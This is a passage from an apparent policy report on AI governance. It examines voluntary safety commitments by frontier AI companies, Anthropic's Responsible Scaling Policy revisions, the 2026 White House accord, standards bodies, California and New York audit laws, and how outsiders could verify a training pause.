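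Mowshowitz also objects to the race itself. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks it would have less influence there.

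This tension is worst when setting an example means slowing down. A company can set an example in security and stay in the lead, but if it slows down and nobody follows, it falls behind and loses some of the influence that was supposed to make others follow.

### Which promises can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check a promise most easily if it includes a named act, a threshold that triggers the act, a date and a judge from outside the company. "We will develop AI responsibly" has none of these. "We will not start pretraining our next model before 1 April unless Crane confirms that it meets this security standard" has all four. The main promises since 2023 have only some of them:

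| Promise | Named act | Threshold | Date | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Some, such as testing models | Models more powerful than existing ones | None | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Pausing training | Levels that Anthropic defined | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publishing a safety framework | Chosen by each company | February 2025 | None |
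| White House Accord, September 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits | None | None | An auditor, but no common one |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Postponing pretraining | None | January 2027 | None |

### What companies did about their 2023 promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for serious dangers, share information about risks and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers from training that a thief would need to run the model, but none of the commitments required them to slow down.

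Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

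OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the scores they report. The second-weakest area was rewards for reporting flaws, with an average of 34.4%. Half the companies scored zero on it, which is odd because a company has to publicize a reward for it to attract reports.

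By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Companies scored 92.2% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many made no models that generate either and received the points automatically.

Low scores don't prove that companies broke their promises, because most of the commitments didn't require them to publish evidence, and describing their defences in detail might help thieves. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the September group, but their higher scores don't prove that the promises worked. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to what the White House wanted. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance, suit each company's role in the industry, and require companies to report what they have done, for example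 after six months.

The scores also give little evidence of whether companies keep promises that become burdensome. Testing and reporting become a burden mainly when they delay a release, and there are signs that companies did less of both when that happened. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model in the spring of 2025, and the first version contained few details. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days.

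### The Seoul commitments and the latest grades

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that were closer to coordinated restraint. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below set thresholds. Several rivals had made the same promise at the same time, but each could choose its own thresholds. No American law required them to follow through, as Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out.

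Compliance was mixed even on the Seoul commitment that had a deadline, which was to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that five of the nine companies it covers had published frameworks. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. France's Mistral and China's Z.ai had both signed in Seoul but still had none about 16 months after the deadline.

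The Future of Life Institute publishes the index twice a year to create "reputational pressure". For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Preventing an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
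| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| SpaceXAI (as xAI) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The grades reflect the judgement of people who are unusually worried about AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action and that its panel includes prominent advocates. The indicators included whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which the institute organised. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

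It is also unclear whether bad grades change what companies do. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, noting that more than half had answered it, whereas hardly any were interested at first. But answering a survey takes very little effort. SpaceXAI fell from fourth place to seventh, so the earlier edition evidently did not prompt it to improve.

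### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Models at the time were at level 2. A model at level 3 might, for example, give someone substantial help in making a biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic itself decided where the levels began, tested the models and judged whether it was complying.

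Anthropic dropped a smaller promise first. In 2023 it said it would define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, and would also design tests to warn that a model was approaching level 4. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. Obsolete found that the current policy lacked the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did define the capabilities that would require level 4 safeguards.

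The company had kept a more important part of its promise by applying the level 3 safeguards to Opus 4, although it was not certain that the model needed them. But the episode showed how easily Anthropic could change the terms. Its board had to approve any revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold itself accountable. The trust was supposed to appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. Six months later, Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

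Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, consider this version the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to Firstpost, the company was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index say that Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. They also credit the new policy for its outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

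The change has a reasonable defence. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. It was also never clear that one company's pause would make the world much safer while its rivals carried on. Anthropic has described its approach to risk as "iterative", and a company that learns its policy is unworkable should arguably say so before a crisis.

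Critics reply that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the pledge. Some recall employees telling them that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider developers' safety promises worthless. He also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

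The critics are right that competition and weak regulation were foreseeable. A pledge to pause is most useful when rivals keep going and no law requires anyone to stop, because otherwise the law or the rivals' own restraint would achieve much of what the pledge is meant to achieve. Anthropic did not break the pledge in the narrow sense, since it did not train a model that the policy forbade, but anyone who had relied on the pledge was left in much the same position as if Anthropic had broken it.

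Dropping the pledge does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Its overall grade in the index was C+ both before and after, and investors still bought its shares in November's record listing. Some recruits or customers may have gone elsewhere, but no published figures show it. Even without the pledge, Anthropic held back training twice later in 2026, on terms it chose itself.

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's remaining promise. Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He did not specify what evidence would change his mind or who would judge it. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to realise in time that he was wrong.

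### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic was not the only company to make its restraint depend on its competitors. The index's reviewers describe the frameworks of the five American developers roughly as follows:

| Developer | Promise to hold back | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will consider pausing, depending on competitors | The company, with outside reviews of its risk reports |
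| OpenAI | May adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do | Leaders, who can override the safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | Effectively cancelled its earlier pause commitments | Unclear |
| Meta | Weakened its earlier pause commitments | The board has no power over releases |
| SpaceXAI | No procedure links its danger thresholds to release decisions | Nobody in particular |

A clause like OpenAI's protects a careful company from losing out to a reckless one. It can also make the company more willing to make a safety promise, because it limits what the company could lose by keeping it. When OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, it said that before relaxing its safeguards it would confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

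Suppose five developers each have such a clause, promising strong safeguards unless a competitor does without them. One careless company then releases the other four from their promises, so the least careful developer effectively sets the standard. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute similarly warns that strict rules no longer apply once competitors ignore them. In the reviewers' view, SpaceXAI's thresholds are already "effectively non-binding", so a rival that wanted an excuse to relax its own safeguards might have one.

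A better clause would let a developer relax a safeguard only after an outside judge had confirmed that its rival lacked it, and would require the developer to restore the safeguard once the rival adopted it. Without an outside judge, a company that wants to go faster can decide for itself that its competitors are behaving badly.

### Four layers and no penalties

The latest promise that several developers have made together is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up:

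1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use, and prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

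The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a passage in which they accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard points out that it sets up no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore look for a lenient auditor, a risk that Alaga and Schuett also saw in letting developers choose their own auditor. The auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or to stop training if the findings are bad.

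Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord could be a useful foundation, since auditors and board committees would make a later promise to slow down easier to check. But it is mostly a promise about internal management. Such promises tend to cost little to keep, so compliance would be weak evidence that these companies would keep a costly one.

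### Would conditional promises last longer?

A conditional commitment should be easier to keep than an unconditional one, because the company does not lose its place by keeping it. In the assurance problem between Alder and Birch, for example, Alder expected a payoff of 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, given a 60% chance that Birch would hold back. If Alder can instead hold back only when Birch does, it gets 4 in 60% of cases and 2 in the rest, or 3.2 on average. Even if Alder fails to notice half the time that Birch is racing, it still expects 2.8, which is better than racing.

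In the prisoner's dilemma, a conditional promise by Alder alone is not enough, because Alder would still do better by racing while Birch held back. The promise can work if Birch makes the same one and each would find out about the other's cheating before acting. Alder then chooses between a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint and a payoff of 1 for a mutual race.

The promises need a shared trigger, though. If Alder promises to stop once Birch has stopped, and Birch promises to stop once Alder has stopped, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. Each could instead promise, for example, to pause on 1 April if Crane has received the same signed promise from the other by then.

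No frontier developer is known to have made a promise this specific. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all expressed support for some kind of joint slowdown or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would want many companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None had settled what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

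An offer to stop if every rival also stops is unlikely to take effect. If eight rivals each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all eight would agree only 43% of the time. A company can therefore appear responsible by making such an offer, without much risk of having to stop. An offer that named two close rivals and a date would be more likely to take effect, so it would be better evidence of whether the company meant it.

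Companies have several reasons to avoid making such an offer. The leader may not want to give its rivals time to catch up. A company may be unable to confirm that its rivals are holding back, and its lawyers may worry that a pact between competitors is illegal. The company also can't reinterpret terms that are precise. Companies may be even more cautious when their commitments are legally enforceable. California's SB 53 allows the state to fine large developers that don't follow the safety framework they publish under it, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for that law instead of relying on its Responsible Scaling Policy.

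Unconditional promises still make sense for less demanding measures, such as publishing risk reports or letting in evaluators, because one company can take them without falling behind its rivals, and the rivals may copy them. For a delay of several months, a conditional promise is more believable. The company could strengthen it by agreeing to give six months' notice before weakening it. Rivals and regulators would then have time to respond, and the company could not drop the promise as soon as it became hard to keep.

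## What power do standards bodies have over AI developers?

A conditional promise works only if both companies agree on what would break it. If Alder and Birch each promise not to start a large training run, they need the same definition of "large" and the same rule for when a run has started. Standards bodies specialise in writing such definitions, but a company can ignore them until someone with power over it requires it to follow them.

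### How experts write a standard

The best-known AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies based in Geneva. Each member country is represented by a national standards organisation, which chooses the experts who draft the standards. Many of these experts work for technology companies.

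A new standard usually goes through these steps:

1. Someone proposes a topic, and the countries on the committee vote on whether to take it up.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The committee comments on the draft, and the experts revise it until most objections are gone.
4. The countries have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
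5. ISO publishes the standard, sometimes after a further vote, and reviews it within five years.

ISO usually schedules 18 months to three years to develop a standard. It also aims for consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important points. A determined minority can therefore delay or soften a draft that most of the experts support.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

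| Route | How it works | What a company risks by ignoring the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in law | A law orders companies to follow the standard | Fines or a ban |
| Presumption of conformity | A law sets a general duty, and regulators presume that a company following the standard has met it | Having to prove compliance some other way |
| Procurement | A buyer accepts only suppliers that comply | Losing the sale |
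| Insurance | An insurer charges non-compliant companies more or refuses to cover them | Higher premiums or no cover |
| Contract | The company promises a partner that it will comply | Damages |
| Standard of care | A court uses the standard to judge whether the company was careless | Losing a negligence case |

Australia plans to use the first route. In November 2026 its government announced that it would turn its AI Standards into law for frontier developers operating there, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Developers would have to report incidents quickly and let outsiders evaluate their models, but none of the announced duties expressly limits training or release. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet defined which companies or models the law will cover.

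A law can also mention standards without requiring anyone to follow them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards into their safety frameworks, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A developer that incorporates very few could presumably comply by saying so.

Buyers and insurers can be just as effective as legislators at getting companies to follow standards. The US Defense Department requires many of its contractors to meet a government cybersecurity standard, and a contractor that falsely claims to meet it can lose the work and face fraud penalties. Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, got its early funding from fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building.

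Following a standard helps a company in court but does not guarantee that it will win. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although few tug owners provided them at the time. A court could similarly find that the AI industry's accepted practices were careless.

### From a draft to a fine

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models shows how a voluntary document can lead to a penalty. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable models. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The law gives little detail on how to reduce these risks, so the code provides it.

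Drafting of the code began in September 2024 with about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaigners. The independent experts who led the work included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states judged it adequate just before the duties took effect on 2 August. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

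Suppose Alder signs the code. It must define levels of risk for its models, say which it considers unacceptable, and continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risk is acceptable. Tests then put its new model at a level Alder has called unacceptable, but Alder releases the model. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test the model itself and ask Alder to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine Alder up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder's turnover is €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Alder can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

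The fine would be for violating the Act, since the code itself has no penalties. Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act, which it would otherwise have to show by other means. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Musk's company, then called xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

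This is the clearest case of a standard that could require a frontier developer to hold back a model, and it covers development as well as release. But Alder decides what level of risk is unacceptable. A company that sets the level high enough may never have to stop, unless the Commission is willing to call its judgement unreasonable.

### What the main bodies can require

| Body or document | Who takes part | What it has produced | Could it require a developer to hold back a model? |
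|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Experts chosen by national standards organisations | ISO/IEC 42001 and other standards | Only under the company's own risk criteria |
| European committee on AI standards | Experts chosen by European standards organisations | Standards for high-risk uses, many still in draft | It could help keep a product off the EU market, but does not limit training |
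| EU code of practice | Independent chairs and about 1,000 participants | The 2025 code | Yes, at a level of risk the company defines |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government staff | Model tests and voluntary guidance | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large American companies | Reports and an agreement to share information | No |

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for how companies organise their work with AI, in December 2023. To comply, a company must have an AI policy, assess risks, put people in charge of them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It can then pay an accredited certifier to check its compliance. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause training. The standard did not prevent this because it does not specify when a company must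 pause.

The European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is writing standards for AI systems in uses the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and education. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the Act's requirements that the standard covers. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committee needed much longer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready, and the EU has since postponed them.

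The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that has no power to regulate AI. In 2024, when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a wider system for examining frontier models before public release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes that system as voluntary too. The government could therefore learn that a model was dangerous and still have to rely on persuasion to delay it.

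Amazon and Meta have joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This agreement could help rivals trust one another, but the Forum is not known to have adopted Alaga and Schuett's suggestion that developers accept a duty to pause as a condition of membership.

### Standards under the White House accord

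The White House accord leaves it to its signatories to develop safety standards at their regular meetings. Until they do, six companies' auditors could run six different sets of tests.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set dates for the next steps. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a committee of each board review compliance by the same day. Auditors may start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. The White House's statement uses the term "internal standards", and it's unclear whether all six companies will share them.

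Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also reportedly planning their own standards body. The idea came from Hassabis, who in July called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) relays a report in The Information that the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, but had not independently verified it. The body would set standards for testing before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors.

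The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most firms that trade for the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that this part of the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They now intend to go ahead without federal oversight.

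Without a law like the one behind FINRA, a developer expelled by the new authority could keep training and selling models. Expulsion would hurt the developer only if customers, insurers or cloud companies cared about membership. The authority's enforcement powers are still undecided, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that a FINRA-style regulator's success would depend on such choices. As reported, the authority would check models before release but would not limit how fast companies train them, even if it had strong powers.

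### State laws that rely on private assessors

American states have started to give private assessors an official role:

| Law | Key date | Role of outside assessors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must describe how they use them | Up to $1 million per violation for a developer |
| California SB 813 | In force from 1 January 2027 | The state approves expert assessors | An assessor can lose its approval |
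| California AB 1405 | Ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029 | Auditors must register and be independent | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Developers must describe how they use them | Up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, but neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

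Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or having a financial interest that could affect their judgement, and requires them to keep their reports for at least ten years. On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to bring several deadlines forward. The state must now publish the criteria for approved assessors by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors that year, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the date for the register.

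SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. CalMatters' summaries of its drafts show that, at first, private organisations would have certified models and withdrawn certification from those that fell short. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A later draft replaced this scheme with a state commission that would have developed standards for assessing models. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed the commission and made clear that developers did not need an audit to build or release a system.

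In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. According to Mondaq, courts may count an audit in the developer's favour, but the exact meaning of the wording is unclear. The change from a presumption of reasonable care to this weaker wording could remove a developer's financial reason to buy an audit. Suppose a hypothetical developer, Alder, has a 5% chance of facing a $1 billion claim, and an audit costs $5 million. If a presumption lowered its chance of losing from 50% to 20%, the audit would save it $15 million on average. If the weaker wording lowers the chance only to 45%, the audit saves $2.5 million on average, less than it costs. But a presumption could also have protected a careless developer that found a lenient certifier.

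The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to SB 53, which relies mainly on safety frameworks and reports. Illinois's SB 315 also gives private assessors a role.

These laws offer one way to give a voluntary pause some legal force. Alder could commit, in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, not to start a training run until a named auditor confirmed its security. California could then fine Alder for starting early. Under AB 1405, an auditor's report must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, so a registered auditor could supply the evidence. But a $1 million fine is trivial to a company that spends billions on training, and Alder could amend its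 framework before the run.

California may go further, because Newsom also asked for recommendations by mid-November 2026 on placing approved assessors inside frontier developers and on a government-verified "kill switch" for their models.

### Why a shared definition could help

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, agree to limit the computing power each uses to train a model. Alder counts only pretraining and finds that it has used 90% of the limit. Birch also counts reinforcement learning and the computing power used to generate training data. It finds that Alder has used 120% and thinks Alder has cheated, although both are honest.

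Disputes like this can destroy an agreement that would otherwise last. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier, suppose each company values the next round at 60% of the current one. If cheating comes to light after one round and both then race forever, holding back is worth 7.5 in total and cheating is worth 6.5, so both hold back. But if there is also a 20% chance in each round that one company mistakes an honest difference in counting for cheating, which also makes both race forever, holding back is worth only about 6.3, less than the 6.5 from cheating. If a shared definition reduces that chance to 10%, holding back is worth about 6.8, so both hold back again. Holding back is worth more than cheating as long as the chance of a mistake is below about 17%.

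When AI developers already have a reason to comply and only need to avoid misunderstandings, a standard can help them coordinate on safety restraint without imposing penalties. It does much less in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where each developer gains by breaking the agreement whatever the others do. A developer can also use the standard to work out how to stay just within the rules while defeating their purpose.

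### Can drafting keep up with the models?

A standard that takes two or three years to write could be out of date before anyone uses it. Slow drafting can also hold up a law that relies on the standard, as the delay to the European high-risk standards suggests. Companies that don't want the law then have a reason to argue over every clause.

The EU code was drafted faster, in about ten months, perhaps partly because independent chairs could decide what to write without waiting for national standards organisations to vote. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* suggests another way to avoid outdated rules, by having independent assessors judge whether a company's controls work instead of prescribing every safeguard. But that gives assessors more discretion and makes companies more tempted to look for a lenient one.

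A more promising answer is to set the method of measurement separately from the limit. A standard for counting the computing power used in a training run might last for years, while the companies or a regulator could change the limit in days. But the companies would still have to agree on the limit, the issue on which their interests differ most.

### Who writes the rules?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the European committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Drafting takes months of largely unpaid work, which a large company can afford more easily than a charity or university. Companies are therefore well placed to block any standard that would slow them down.

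Large developers might also write standards that only they can afford to meet. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He said he wanted guardrails too, and that the dispute was over who wrote them. Senator Sanders objected that the world needed binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

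Some industry involvement is hard to avoid, because the people who know how to measure frontier training runs mostly work for the companies that do them. Rivals on the same committee may also catch one another's attempts to tilt a standard in their own favor, but they are less likely to object to a weak standard that suits them all. Independent leadership is only a partial safeguard. The EU code had independent chairs and still lets each company define unacceptable risk. The nuclear industry's inspectors show that an industry-run body can be demanding, but a federal regulator backed them.

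Developers have proposed a stronger role for government. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes standards for independent evaluators and legal authority to block dangerous releases, with fines based on a company's global revenue that rise with repeated violations. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These limits would spare most smaller companies the cost, which partly answers Gomez, but would not give them a say in the rules.

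### Does a certificate mean a safer model?

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. The certifier checks that the company has a process for assessing risks and follows it, so two companies could both be certified even if one accepted ten times as much risk as the other. A certificate might do harm if customers or politicians mistook it for proof that a model was safe.

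Still, a better process sometimes leads to better results. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) found that American factories certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than similar factories without certificates. ISO 14001 sets no pollution limits but requires outside audits, which Responsible Care lacked during the years King and Lenox studied. This finding is more encouraging for safety than for restraint, because reducing pollution can save a factory money on waste and fines, whereas a developer that delays a training run mostly loses money.

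Standards for results are also harder to write for AI than for pollution. A factory can measure what comes out of its chimney, but no accepted test shows that a frontier model will not cause a disaster. When Eswatini's national standards authority opened an AI centre in October 2026, it planned to draw on ISO/IEC 42001. However, allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that any certification service would have to wait for validated assessment methods.

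A standard for restraint could avoid much of this difficulty, because an auditor can establish whether a company trained a model without knowing whether the model is safe. For example, an auditor who can see the company's computers could check whether it followed the rule "No pretraining run above this amount of computing power before 1 April." None of the bodies described here has published a standard like that for companies to put in a contract or a safety framework.

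## Can outsiders check that a developer is holding back?

A rule against large training runs is little use between rivals unless each can find out quickly when another breaks it, because slow detection makes cheating more profitable. How hard a breach is to detect depends on what the company has promised to hold back.

Suppose Alder, one of the two invented developers, promises Birch that it will not start a large pretraining run before April. To break the promise, Alder would need tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks. The run would show up in the software that assigns jobs to chips, in copies of the half-trained model saved during training, and in the electricity bill. Dozens of employees would know about it. But Birch could see almost none of this from outside. Birch could learn little even from Alder's electricity use, because Alder's data centres use a great deal of power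 whether they are training a model or serving customers.

If Alder instead promises not to use a finished model inside the company for 14 days, it can break the promise with a few servers that are already running. The main evidence would be Alder's own log of who used the model and for what, and Alder could alter it.

To check a limit on the rate of improvement, someone has to run the same tests on all of Alder's best models over many months, including the unreleased ones, and work out how fast the scores are rising, because no single act breaks the limit. If the testers miss even one secret model, they could underestimate how fast the company is improving.

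### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had embedded six evaluators from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

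Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the missing text. These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers of evaluator that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
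| Middle | More information | Without approval, but with redactions the evaluator can dispute | None named |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. The company is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

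The excluded information would probably not stop METR from checking a pause, because METR can see that training has begun without knowing how the model is designed. A bigger problem is that it is unclear from the reported terms whether the six can see every job on Anthropic's chips, or whether they could promptly tell a rival their findings. Anthropic also named no outside judge for its decision to delay pretraining until January, although METR's staff were already in the building when it announced the delay.

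### What evaluators may publish

Such generous terms looked unlikely ten days before the announcement. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story, published in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

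Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators control their methods and conclusions and decide what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

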